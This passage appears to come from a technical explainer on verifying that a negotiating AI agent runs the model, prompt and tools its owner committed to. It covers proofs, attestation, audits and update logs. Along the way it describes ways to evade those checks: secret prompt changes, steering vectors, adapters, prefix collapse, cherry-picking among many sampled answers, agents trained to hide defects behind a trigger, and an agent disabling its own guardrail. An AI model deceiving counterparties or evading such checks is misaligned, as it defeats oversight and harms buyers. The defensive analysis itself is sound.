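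In a second mode, A first sends a hash of its record, and B or the auditor then releases a random seed that determines the samples, so A gets only one draw. This mode takes only 51 token samples, though, and two false tokens escape detection 71% of the time. Song says that FlashProve-Next does not try to prevent small changes to the output. Sable checks every token, so a full proof of an integer model is better evidence when one word in a message decides whether A has disclosed the defect.

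#### Honest runs and proving times

The rounding limits are useful only if honest machines stay inside them. Song first checked 392,928 blocks from two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found no false rejections. The closest honest result reached 99.4% of its limit. Later tests on five models, including Llama-3.2-1B again and two mixture-of-experts models, covered about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and expert layers and 1.96 million smaller operations, and also found no false rejections. Those runs used ordinary inputs, and nobody has yet searched systematically for inputs that push an honest GPU over the limit.

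One common configuration failed. By default, PyTorch, the software library that most of these models run on, lets the GPU keep partial sums in bfloat16 when it multiplies long matrices. When Qwen3-0.6B read prompts with this option on, three quarters of the 3,024 rows tested from two kinds of matrix exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31. Turning the option off and computing the final scores at 32 bits reduced throughput in vLLM by 1.2% to 2.7%. A provider that left the option on would fail its own checks, but it could not use the option to get a false answer past them.

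FlashProve-Next changes serving more than its description suggests. The provider has to change this setting and use Song's sampling rule, which slowed Qwen3-0.6B by 4% to 7%. The recording code slowed Qwen3-4B by a further 1% to 13%.

The proofs are slow for now. The full 315-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer. The answer was 152 tokens long, including the hidden prompt and reasoning, and the user saw ten of them. The 153-sample mode with an outside seed took 450 seconds of proving on a larger workstation GPU and 570 seconds in total, roughly 100 times as long as generating the answer. The hardware, number of samples and proof method all changed between the two runs, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the speedup. For Qwen3-4B, Song has published only a trial with six samples, far too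 few for the guarantee. FlashProve has proved models with hundreds of billions of weights, and Sable has proved models with tens of billions.

### When a missing proof gives something away

A missing proof also leaks information about the numbers that A wants to hide. Song shows that if honest answers fail for numerical reasons once in 2²⁰ cases, someone who sends 2²⁰ requests (about a million) has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A simulator without the weights could not reproduce where the failures occur, so the system no longer meets the definition of zero knowledge.

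A rival who suspects that A built its agent from a particular open model can look for prompts on which that model's floating-point and integer versions disagree, and send them to A. If A provides no proofs for those prompts, the rival has good evidence that the agent came from that model.

A cannot cover this up by blaming an outage because, as Song points out, an announcement triggered by a failed proof reveals the same information as the failure. The design allows about one missing proof per million answers, but only from crashes and similar faults unrelated to the hidden numbers. Numerical failures must never happen, which requires the GPU's routines to stay within their published rounding limits. The PyTorch setting broke those limits.

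Honest failures are also a problem for B, who can treat a missing proof as a failed check only if such failures are very rare. If one in a hundred of A's proofs went missing for innocent reasons, A could cheat in the message about the defect and blame the missing proof on rounding.

### What "the same model" can mean

Attestation covers the serving software itself, so it needs no stand-in for the served model, and rounding never causes an honest answer to be rejected. But the machine checks the weights only as it loads them, and nothing checks the calculation that follows. If a faulty GPU corrupted some weights in memory, the attestation would still pass, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would fail.

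The methods therefore support different claims about A's agent:

| "The same model" means | Evidence | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| The same bits | Attestation that covers the weights, or an auditor's exact re-run | The answer, as the batch changes |
| The same integer function | Sable, FlashProve | Quality, compared with the floating-point original |
| The same within tolerance | FlashProve-Next | The rounding, and any share of the work or tokens below the threshold |

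The rounding column matters to B because A could exploit rounding differences. Song cites recent work in which tampered weights turn otherwise harmless rounding differences between software versions into different outputs. A could try to build an agent that discloses defects when run on the auditor's software and conceals them when run on A's. The weights would be identical bit for bit, and both runs would stay within the rounding limits. Under attestation, B can defend against this by requiring the auditor to test the agent on the software version named in the measurements, at several batch sizes. FlashProve-Next commits to the configuration that A serves, so the auditor would have to test that one too. An integer function prevents this attack because the rounding is part of the function and is the same on every machine.

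## Prompts, tools and selected answers outside the proof

If firm A serves exactly the integer function the auditor tested and sends B a valid proof with every message, B knows which weights produced each message. But a model's answer also depends on its input text, and A writes much of that text.

### Changing an agent without touching its weights

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a real case that people who doubt the value of proving weights can cite. Anthropic published the system card (a company's public description of a new model) for Claude Fable on 9 June 2026. According to Forethought, the card announced that a classifier would look for customers who used Fable to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbid. When the classifier found one, Anthropic would make Fable's help worse without telling the customer, using methods that included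 changing the prompt, adding steering vectors and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the server adds to a layer's activations to push the model toward some behaviour.

This seems to contradict Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and asks it to be open about any help it holds back. After public criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan and now visibly sends such requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

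All three methods leave the original weight file as it was, so its hash would still match. They differ in what other evidence would reveal them:

| Method | Attested machine with the right weights hash | Zero-knowledge proof of the committed calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Passes, unless the measured code hashes the prompt | Passes, unless the public statement fixes the prompt |
| Steering vector | Passes if the measured software allows steering | Fails, because the layer's output no longer follows from its input |
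| Extra weights | Passes if the measured software allows them | Fails, unless the committed calculation has a place for them |

Forethought points out that a company could apply such changes to one political party or a single person, and undo them quickly. An outsider would find them much harder to notice than a change in training. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that cover the model and everything around it, and it now doubts that specifications for the model alone are as useful as people thought.

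Providers also use prompts to change answers for legitimate reasons. Willison, who blogs about AI software, quotes a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about events after the model's training, including export controls, with instructions for answering questions about them. Without the notice, the same weights could produce answers denying that the events took place.

On a personal blog, Kind lists four things that verifiable inference should guarantee. The first is input integrity, which means that the model receives the same input the customer sent. A negotiating agent breaks this rule by design, because it always reads A's instructions along with B's message.

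### One agent, two price floors

B wants twenty pumps. All prices here are in thousands of dollars per pump. In March, A's hidden system prompt includes the line "Accept any price of 80 or more." B offers 85, and the agent accepts.

In June, B wants twenty more. A has changed the line to "Accept any price of 90 or more." B offers 85 again, the agent refuses, and B pays 90, which costs it an extra $100,000. B suspects that A has retuned the agent, so it checks the proofs from both months. Both are valid and identify the January weights.

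Write m for B's message and everything earlier in the conversation, s for the system prompt, and N for B's nonce, from which the seed r follows. If the public statement covers the weights but not the prompt, it looks like this:

Public: C_W, m, y, N

Claim: A knows weights W and a text s such that C_W commits to W and y = F(W, s ‖ m, r)

The public list doesn't restrict s, so A can use any text for it. The claim holds for the March answer with the March prompt and for the June answer with the June prompt.

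A is entitled to raise its price, but it could do much worse by choosing s. It could set s to "Reply with this sentence and nothing else: The pump has no known defects." An obedient model will write the sentence, and the proof will verify. For almost any answer A wants, some prompt makes the audited weights produce it, so B learns very little about what the agent would have said on its own from a proof that doesn't constrain the prompt.

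A fix is to have A publish a commitment to the prompt as well, C_s:

Public: C_W, **C_s**, m, y, N

Claim: A knows W, s **and a random number k** such that C_W commits to W, **C_s = H(k ‖ s)** and y = F(W, s ‖ m, r)

If A published C_s in March, A cannot prove the June answer against it, because the June prompt does not match. A must either send no proof or publish a new C_s, and B will notice in either case. The trick with the dictated sentence also fails, because A would have had to write the sentence into the prompt before the conversation began.

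The random number k makes C_s a hiding commitment. Without k, a buyer who knew the rest of the prompt could hash it with "80 or more", "81 or more" and so on, and would find A's floor within a hundred tries.

Like the weight commitment, C_s should come from a public registry. Otherwise A could give each buyer a different commitment, and each would look constant to the buyer who received it.

### How FlashProve-Next commits to hidden text

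Sable puts the whole prompt in the public statement, so B would see A's price floor. Song notes that FlashProve and the other full proof systems do not model hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. FlashProve-Next covers both.

The published identifier, model_id, is a hash of the weight commitments and a separate commitment to the parts that change often, such as the hidden prompts, the templates and the key for random sampling. Every proof opens the whole hidden prompt inside the zero-knowledge calculation and checks that the model's input contains it. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length so that the proof's size does not reveal the prompt's length.

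FlashProve-Next checks only samples of the computation, but it checks the full prompt every time. This makes the proof only slightly larger. Opening all the hidden settings adds 300,000 to 400,000 numbers to a proof that, for Qwen3-0.6B, contains 5.25 billion. That proof covered a system prompt of 11 tokens and 116 tokens of hidden reasoning. In a separate test, Song changed the hidden prompt and built a complete proof, which the verifier rejected.

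Templates can also be abused. A template marks which text comes from the provider, the customer or a tool, and the model gives each a different weight. FlashProve-Next converts each kind of text to tokens separately, and only the provider's fixed template can produce the special tokens that mark the boundaries. Text in a tool's reply therefore cannot be marked as an instruction from A.

Changing the prompt is less convenient. Each change gives a new model_id, and the current version then has to rerun a setup proof that is otherwise done once. For Qwen3-0.6B, this proof took about an hour of GPU time. Song also made prompt updates look the same to outsiders as weight updates. This protects A's secrets, but B cannot tell a new price floor from a retuned agent and has to treat both as a new agent.

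Checking only a sample of the computation allows an attack that Song calls prefix collapse. The provider runs the beginning of the text through the first few layers, then records zeros for it in all later layers. Most checks still pass because the later layers are consistent with those zeros. If the zeros start after layer 6 of 80, the provider skips 92% of the work on that text, yet Song estimates that only about 4% of the computation would count as bad, well below the threshold of one half.

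Song considers this an exotic way to save computing and leaves it out of scope. But the system prompt comes at the beginning of the text, so A could commit to a prompt that orders the agent to disclose every defect, have the auditor approve it, and then blank it out in most of the layers. If 4% of the computation in each of the two pools that Song samples were bad, all 210 samples would miss it about once in 5,300 attempts, and A can make far more attempts than that. Nobody has measured how well a model writes with part of its input blanked out this way, so the trick may not be practical. A proof of every layer, such as Sable's, rules it out.

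### Constancy without content

The prompt commitment lets B check that the prompt is the same in June as in March, but it doesn't reveal what the prompt contains. If A's March prompt already included "avoid the subject of defects", every proof will verify for years with that instruction in place.

Even a constant prompt can produce a change. A could commit in March to this line:

"Accept any price of 80 or more. If the buyer is firm B and has bought before, accept 90 or more."

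The commitment never changes, and B still pays more in June. A prompt that contains the date can change the model's behaviour on a chosen day in the same way.

Someone therefore has to read the prompt. In the simplest arrangement, A shows s and k to the auditor, who checks that they hash to C_s and signs C_s if the text is acceptable, while B learns nothing about the floor.

A could also prove a fact about the hidden text. Suppose A publishes the whole prompt with a gap in place of the price. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed prompt is the published text with a whole number between 50 and 100 in the gap. B can then read every instruction and see that none concerns defects, while A's floor stays secret. The proof should take little computation, because a prompt is tiny compared with the weights. This method doesn't suit companies that consider the wording of their prompts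 a trade secret.

Regulators are beginning to ask for system prompts. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI must include the system prompt in their Model Reports. Someone outside the company can then see the prompt, but the rule applies only to developers of general-purpose models, so it would not cover a pump seller. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches rules that rival governments might agree on. Under one, developers would commit to their models and "scaffolds" (the prompts and software that turn a model into a working agent) without revealing either, and at least one independent governing body would hold the commitments.

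But reading the prompt isn't enough, because a model told to disclose defects may still fail to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns against mistaking written instructions for actual performance, and argues that safety assessments must at least evaluate outputs. The auditor has to test the January weights together with the committed prompt, and test again whenever the prompt changes.

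### Memory and retrieved documents

An agent also reads text that nobody wrote into its prompt, some of it from earlier in the conversation. B can check the visible messages, and Chantasantitam and colleagues attest to them with a hash of the history. But modern agents produce hidden reasoning, which they read again later.

Suppose that while writing its third message, A's agent notes in its hidden reasoning: "The seal fails below freezing. Mention this if the buyer will use the pump outdoors." In the ninth message, B says the site is in Alaska. A wants to delete the note before the agent replies.

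FlashProve-Next prevents this with a chain of hashes. After each turn i, the provider publishes an anchor:

anchorᵢ = H(model_id, session, i, anchorᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(yᵢ), H(hidden historyᵢ), random number)

Here xᵢ is the request, yᵢ is the visible answer, and the hidden history is whatever later turns will read. The next proof opens the previous anchor and checks that the model received exactly that history. If A deletes the note, the history no longer matches the anchor. The anchor also includes the model_id, so B can see if A switches prompts between messages.

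Song tested the chain with Qwen3-0.6B on a twenty-turn session that grew to 18,506 tokens. Committing to the history at the last turn took less than a second because the system hashes only the new part of the history.

The chain does not stop A from returning to the state after the fifth message and continuing with a different sixth message. B can detect this only if it keeps the latest anchor it has verified. Notes the agent carries over from conversations with other buyers are also outside the chain unless A commits to them separately.

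A's agent probably retrieves pump data from a collection of A's documents, and an honest agent that finds no defect report will answer that it knows of none. A could publish a Merkle root of the collection and open each document that the agent reads, to show B that the document belongs to the collection. But A could still hand the agent the brochure and withhold the test report. To rule this out, A also has to prove that the search was fair. Search programs usually score every document by its similarity to the question, so the proof would have to show that no unread document scored higher than the ones the agent read. Proof systems already do this kind of comparison when a mixture-of-experts router selects its experts.

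B would then know that the agent read the most relevant documents in a fixed collection, but A could still have left a report out of that collection.

### Tool results

Agents call other programs, known as tools, to search the web, query databases or run calculations. The tool's reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. If A invents a reply, the audited model will run correctly on false input.

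Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, built a system that proves a whole agent run, including its tool calls. Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves a finished text in one pass, here the complete transcript. A transcript for B's question might contain:

1. B's message: "Are there any known defects?"
2. The agent's call to a defects database
3. The database's reply
4. The agent's answer

The proof checks the tokens in lines 2 and 4 against the model's scores. The model did not generate the tokens in line 3, so they need different evidence. zkAgent attaches a separate proof to each tool's reply.

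For a tool on somebody else's web server, the separate proof uses zkTLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, A and the server both hold the session keys, so A could forge a reply. In a common form of zkTLS, a notary holds part of the key while the reply arrives, so A cannot forge it alone. Primus Labs' *Provable Agent Execution* explains that the resulting proof shows that a particular request was sent and that the server returned a particular response, without revealing passwords or other session data. For a tool that A runs itself, such as a price calculator, zkAgent uses a zkVM, a system that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on a given input.

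On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to generate the proof, or about three and a half minutes in all. This was 767 times as fast as zkGPT, mostly because zkGPT needs a new proof for each token. Checking took 0.42 seconds, compared with more than an hour for zkGPT. On a real coding assistant's run, zkAgent made the proof in 99.74 seconds, and the verifier checked it in 0.28 seconds. These are good results for a proof that covers so much, but Qwen2.5-32B has hundreds of times as many weights as GPT-2, and a negotiation soon exceeds 512 tokens.

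FlashProve-Next checks tool use less strictly. If B runs the tool, B sees the reply and includes it in its next message. If A runs the tool, A must commit to the reply before learning which parts of the computation the proof will sample. A cannot change the reply after that, but it can still make one up, and Song lists the truth of tool results among the things the system does not protect.

Even with zkTLS, a reply can be false. If the defects database belongs to A, and A deleted the entry last week, the proof will correctly show that A's server answered "none". A could also falsely tell the agent that the database had timed out, because A does not have to prove that no reply arrived. B's best protection is to choose the source. For example, A and B could agree that the agent must consult a register run by an insurer before it answers any question about defects, and that an answer without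 a valid proof of that call does not count. Primus Labs describes similar policies, such as requiring an agent to query a certain price source before it trades.

Many firms in A's position have no weights to commit to, because they rent a model from an AI company and add their own prompts and tools. *VET Your Agent* (2025) presents a framework for such cases. The agent's owner publishes an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's configuration and the kind of proof each part requires. The framework accepts trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and notarized TLS transcripts. The researchers built a version for an agent that calls a rented model. A notarized transcript can show B that the AI company's server returned this answer to this full prompt. B still has to trust the AI company about the weights, but that company has no stake in the sale of pumps.

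### Adapters loaded beside the weights

Adapters and steering vectors can come fully inside the proof. The usual kind of adapter adds the product of two thin tables to a weight matrix. Take the small matrix from the earlier example:

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] + [0, 1]ᵀ × [0, 1] = [[1, 2], [3, 5]]

The adapter has changed the 4 to a 5, but the committed file still contains a 4, so the January commitment doesn't expose the retuning it was supposed to expose. One of Qwen2.5-32B's larger matrices is 5,120 by 27,648 and contains 142 million numbers. An adapter for it, made of a 5,120-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-27,648 matrix, needs about 524,000. A could keep a different adapter for each buyer.

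A zero-knowledge proof catches the substitution unless the committed calculation has a place for an adapter. If A has a legitimate use for adapters, the statement needs a commitment to the adapter as well as to the weights, and attested software has to hash the adapter too. This closes the gap, but the auditor has to test each adapter together with the base model, since testing them separately would not show how the agent behaves.

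### Filters that edit the answer

Companies often run an agent with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks the ones that break a rule. B has to worry that A could use a guardrail to delete the agent's sentence about freezing, or could promise one that blocks false statements and never run it.

A proof that ties the answer to the model's output already exposes a deletion, because the edited text differs from what the model wrote. If A has good reason to use a filter G, the proved statement can include it as y = G(F(W, x, r)), with G public or committed. Blocking is harder to object to. FlashProve-Next accepts an empty answer when a public code shows that an outside classifier blocked the request before the model ran. A could block every question about defects this way, although B would see the code and could draw conclusions from it.

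*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted hardware to show that a promised guardrail ran, but the evidence does not cover the model. The open-source guardrail sits inside a wrapper program that controls everything going in and out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the hardware does not measure. For each message, the hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the input and the response. Anyone can rebuild the wrapper from its source code and compare the measurements.

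They tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with an OpenClaw agent, an open-source program that can run tools and chat on services such as Telegram. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the check correctly failed every time. Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times as much as the small server that would otherwise be enough, because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

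The evidence shows that the guardrail ran, and guardrails make many mistakes. Jin and colleagues measured two, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 and a program called Loki that checks claims against the web:

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Share of bad cases it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 54% | 59% |
| Loki | False claims | 81% | 71% |

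A dishonest developer can deliberately get a false answer past the guardrail. The guardrail has to be open source for the evidence to mean anything, so the developer can test answers on a private copy until a false one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way while presenting valid evidence. They insist that nobody should advertise such evidence as proof of safety.

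If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail meant to monitor it. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only prompts and other text that cannot execute, and recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the community considers best practice.

In their tests, the agent's model and the safety classifier both ran on outside companies' servers, which the wrapper called over the internet. The user could see from the attested code which servers it called, but had to decide whether to trust them. This is the reverse of a proof about weights, because B would know that A's promised filter had checked the message about the defect but nothing about the model that wrote it. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, but a fact checker that searches the web will not find a defect that only A knows about.

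### Running the agent many times

Everything in an answer can be genuine and the answer can still mislead, if A ran the agent 300 times and sent the one it liked. Suppose the audited agent wrongly denies the defect in 1% of its answers. The chance that at least one of n answers contains the denial is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 95% for n = 300. If each answer has 300 tokens, that makes 90,000 tokens, less than four minutes' work for one GPU running Solberg's engine. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers would take about 40 minutes, or a few minutes on ten GPUs. A has to prove only the answer that it sends. An auditor who saw one false denial in a thousand tests would probably call the agent honest, and A could still produce the denial whenever it wanted.

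Solberg's design prevents this by deriving the seed from B's nonce. FlashProve-Next is weaker here because it mixes B's nonce with a second one that the provider draws for each attempt, after seeing the request. Song added the provider's nonce because a customer could otherwise repeat the same nonce with many prompts and learn about the model's hidden scores. But the provider can now redraw its nonce until it likes the result, and Song states that the system does not prevent this.

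An old technique for tossing a coin over the telephone would solve the problem:

1. Before B writes its message, A draws a nonce and sends B its hash.
2. B sends the message with its own nonce.
3. A reveals its nonce, and the seed is a hash of both.

A cannot change its nonce after seeing the message, and B cannot predict the seed. If A claims that its server crashed, B should insist on the same pair of nonces for the retry. The agent will give the same answer, so A gains nothing by falsely claiming a crash.

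On attested hardware, the measured software often draws the random numbers itself, but A can still select an answer because it carries the messages between B and the machine. It can deliver B's message 300 times, or to 300 identical machines, and forward one signed answer. The measured software should therefore also compute its seed from the nonces. Alternatively, the machine can encrypt each answer so that only B can read it, which prevents A from choosing among answers by their content. A seller would rarely agree to that, since it wants to know what its agent has promised.

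Fixing the seed only works if A can't vary anything else. If A controls a time stamp in the prompt, the order of the retrieved documents or the wording of a tool's reply, it can change one of these slightly and get a new answer each time. Greedy decoding has the same weakness, even without random draws. A therefore has to commit to all of these inputs before it sees B's message, or derive them from the message by a public rule. If a tool's reply changes over time, as a stock price does, A still has some choice over the reply because it can choose when to call the tool.

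### Answers outside the channel, and broken promises

The proof doesn't cover what A tells B through other channels. If the agent tells B about the seal, A's sales manager can call an hour later and say that the engineers have fixed it. A can also run a second chat agent on its website without proofs. The two firms can deal with this only by agreement, for example with a clause that A's statements about the product count only if they come with a valid proof. B also has to wait for the proof before it acts on an answer, because the proof arrives after the text.

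A can also refuse to honour the deal. The proof shows that the agent accepted 85 in March, but not that A allowed the agent to bind the company or that A will deliver twenty pumps.

Software can enforce the terms of some sales. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a design in which an agent buys a computation over the web, and the payment goes through only if the seller supplies a valid proof. Without such a mechanism, the seller can take the money and then withhold the result or send a different one. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem, and Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that two parties cannot solve it without a third party they both trust. Proof-gated payment suits goods that consist of data, because a program can check the whole delivery, whereas it cannot check whether a pump leaks.

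B could put its payment for the pumps in escrow with a bank until an inspector has seen them. Before the negotiation starts, B should also get A to sign a promise to honour any price the committed agent accepts with a valid proof, up to an agreed total. If A then backs out, B can go to court with the signed contract and a proof that its condition was met.

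## What fixed weights tell the other party

Suppose A commits to its weights and hidden prompt, uses B's nonce for the seed, and sends a valid proof with every message. B then knows that the agent it deals with in June is the one A committed to in January, but not whether that agent is honest.

If the proofs for two answers match the same commitment, the same model produced both, but the commitment doesn't show what kind of model it is. A may advertise its agent as a very large model trained by pump engineers, and no proof about the agent's answers supports either claim. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can send valid proofs for a model that takes far less computing than its published size suggests. This mostly harms customers who pay for size, since B would be content with a small model that gave true answers.

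B has more to fear from what A did before committing to the weights. Suppose A retuned the agent in December to conceal defects from anyone ordering more than ten pumps, then published the commitment in January. Every answer that conceals a defect will pass verification, because the committed weights produced it.

The auditor's tests may not reveal that an agent conceals defects. If the agent conceals a defect at random in one conversation in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that 500 test conversations will all miss it. If it does so only when a buyer orders more than ten pumps, an auditor who never places such an order will never see the behaviour, however many tests it runs.

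B could also ask where the weights came from. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to attach a training history to them. For each training step, the trainer commits to short summaries of the weights before the step, the data, and the weights after it. A verifier repeats a random share of the steps and compares the results. If A disguised 100 steps of evasion training as something else and the verifier repeated 5% of all steps, the chance of missing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but the verifier would miss a single false step 95% of the time. Even a true history doesn't show what the agent learned, since ordinary sales transcripts might teach evasion too.

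### Tying test results to a hash

B relies on the auditor to have tested the right weights and reported the results correctly, and A has to let the auditor hold the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce both kinds of trust by running the tests inside a TEE:

1. The TEE starts, creates a pair of keys, and attests to its software and its public key.
2. A encrypts the weights for the TEE. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring program, so neither side sees the other's files.
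3. The TEE hashes everything, runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The TEE publishes an attestation in a public log that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the result.
5. When B talks to the agent later, the serving TEE fetches this record and stops if A has loaded weights with a different hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that includes the test result.

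Keeping the questions secret stops A from training the agent on them. But it also means B can't judge whether the questions were good, so B still depends on the auditor to have included some about large orders.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They compared it with the same processor cores without an enclave, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits:

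| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore costs 2.2 times as much as the bare processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio of enclave to GPU as 21.7, but that figure compares the bare processor with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect about a fivefold overhead on confidential GPUs, and the Blackwell measurements suggest it could be much lower.

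An audit happens once per version, so even the slow prototype might be fast enough for A. A test of 500 sales conversations of 2,000 tokens each would cost $58 and take a little over six days. B should check that the tested hash is the hash in use, because the design also lets a provider test a quantized copy and serve the original. The auditor or a third party should own the machine, because TEEs are vulnerable to physical attacks.

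*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of a trusted chip. The auditor chooses a type of score and the passing range, and A commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so A cannot prepare the committed agent for them. A then runs the weights on the texts and proves the score.

The usual score is the loss, which is the sum of −log(p) over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Suppose the auditor's text has a buyer asking about defects and an answer that begins "Yes, the seal". If the agent gives those three words probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 1.0, ignoring the comma. An agent retuned to conceal defects might give "Yes" a probability of 0.01, which raises the loss to 5.4. The auditor could also write two versions of a set of conversations, one with B as the buyer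 and one with another firm, and require nearly equal losses.

For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up the times of separate operations, mostly measured on made-up numbers, and did not time whole proofs. At 131 seconds each, 500 short conversations would take a GPU about 18 hours. Proving the training itself takes far more computing. An earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds for a single training step of an image classifier with about 10 million weights.

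The loss measures the probability the agent assigns to an answer the auditor wrote, which is weaker evidence than the agent's own output after nineteen messages. A also learns the texts during the test, so the auditor needs new texts for every version. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

A buyer can verify a true fact about a product and still misunderstand what the product is. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The item is an elephant, and the buyer didn't think to ask how much water it drinks. The paper concludes that buyers ask better questions once they can see the product itself.

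A could publish the weights. B could then hold any conversation it liked with the agent and check every answer by rerunning the model, without needing a proof. But nobody can reliably find a hidden trigger by inspecting 32 billion weights, so even with more tests B could not be certain that the agent had none. A would also lose its trade secret, and any buyer could rehearse the negotiation repeatedly to find the argument that gets the lowest price.

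### When the agent changes

Each of these results applies to only one hash, and A will want to improve its agent. A new commitment shows that the agent has changed but doesn't prevent the change, and most companies don't provide such commitments.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer names for particular versions and seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider check that the model answering is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases over nineteen months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't match the two sets of names.

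Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest to what B needs. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can go back to the same package it tested. Without an attestation or a proof, the customer still relies on Replicate to run the package that matches the hash.

A could publish its commitments in an append-only log, a public list that A can extend but cannot rewrite unnoticed. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one built on a Merkle tree. The tree's root depends on every entry and their order, so anyone who saved an old root can tell if A deletes or reorders something. If nobody outside A saves the roots, A can rebuild the whole log undetected. A could also show B one log and the auditor another, so B and the auditor should compare roots.

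If A switches to a retuned agent on 3 June, negotiates with B on 5 June and switches back on 6 June, the log shows both changes but not which version answered whom. Each proof includes a commitment, so B knows which version wrote the messages it received, but not what other buyers got. A could log fifty versions and use one of them only with B. The log therefore needs a rule that only one version is in force at a time, and B has to check that the messages it received came from the version in force that day. If A already publishes a nightly Merkle root for sampling, the root can also cover which version handled each conversation, and the auditor can then check some of those records.

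B would also like to know about a change before it happens. If A must log a new commitment fourteen days before using it, B can ask for an audit, finish the purchase under the old version or walk away. The auditor needs the new weights from the first day of that period. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain computers, includes one operator's complaint that some projects release the code for an upgrade only hours before it takes effect, leaving too little time for even a cursory look. A notice period delays urgent repairs, but A can switch the agent off and let its staff negotiate in the meantime.

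Software can enforce such rules. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), of the confidential-computing company Phala, point out in *Dstack* that a TEE alone cannot stop its owner from deploying new code. Their system keeps a list of approved versions in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The developers submit the hash of a new version, the people named in the contract sign it, and the blockchain records the signatures. A separate key service gives the application's secret keys only to TEEs that run an approved version.

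If the agent signed its messages with such a key, if the hash covered the weights, and if the auditor had to approve each version, then a retuned agent could not sign as A's agent. The contract could also enforce the fourteen days. A could still launch a second agent, but B would notice its different key.

### When B can believe a final offer

In June, A's agent says that its lowest price is $90,000 per pump. Each pump costs A $70,000 to make and is worth $100,000 to B. B suspects that A would rather sell at $85,000 than lose the sale, so B waits. If B knew that nobody at A could lower the price before B needs the pumps, B would have no reason to wait and would pay $90,000.

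*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists trusted hardware among the tools for delegating conditional commitments to machines. A fixed agent meets only part of the requirement. B also has to know the agent's floor, and A must have no way around the agent, such as a sales manager who can make deals by phone.

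Believable commitments can also do damage. If B's agent has just as firmly promised never to pay more than 80, the two firms make no deal and lose 30 on each of twenty pumps, or $600,000 in all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship and remove any recourse when the stakes are high.

#### Agents that forget

Some promises require the agent to forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies games in which a player can visibly erase part of its memory, as a program in a TEE might. In one example, which the paper credits to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the shopkeeper doesn't know it.

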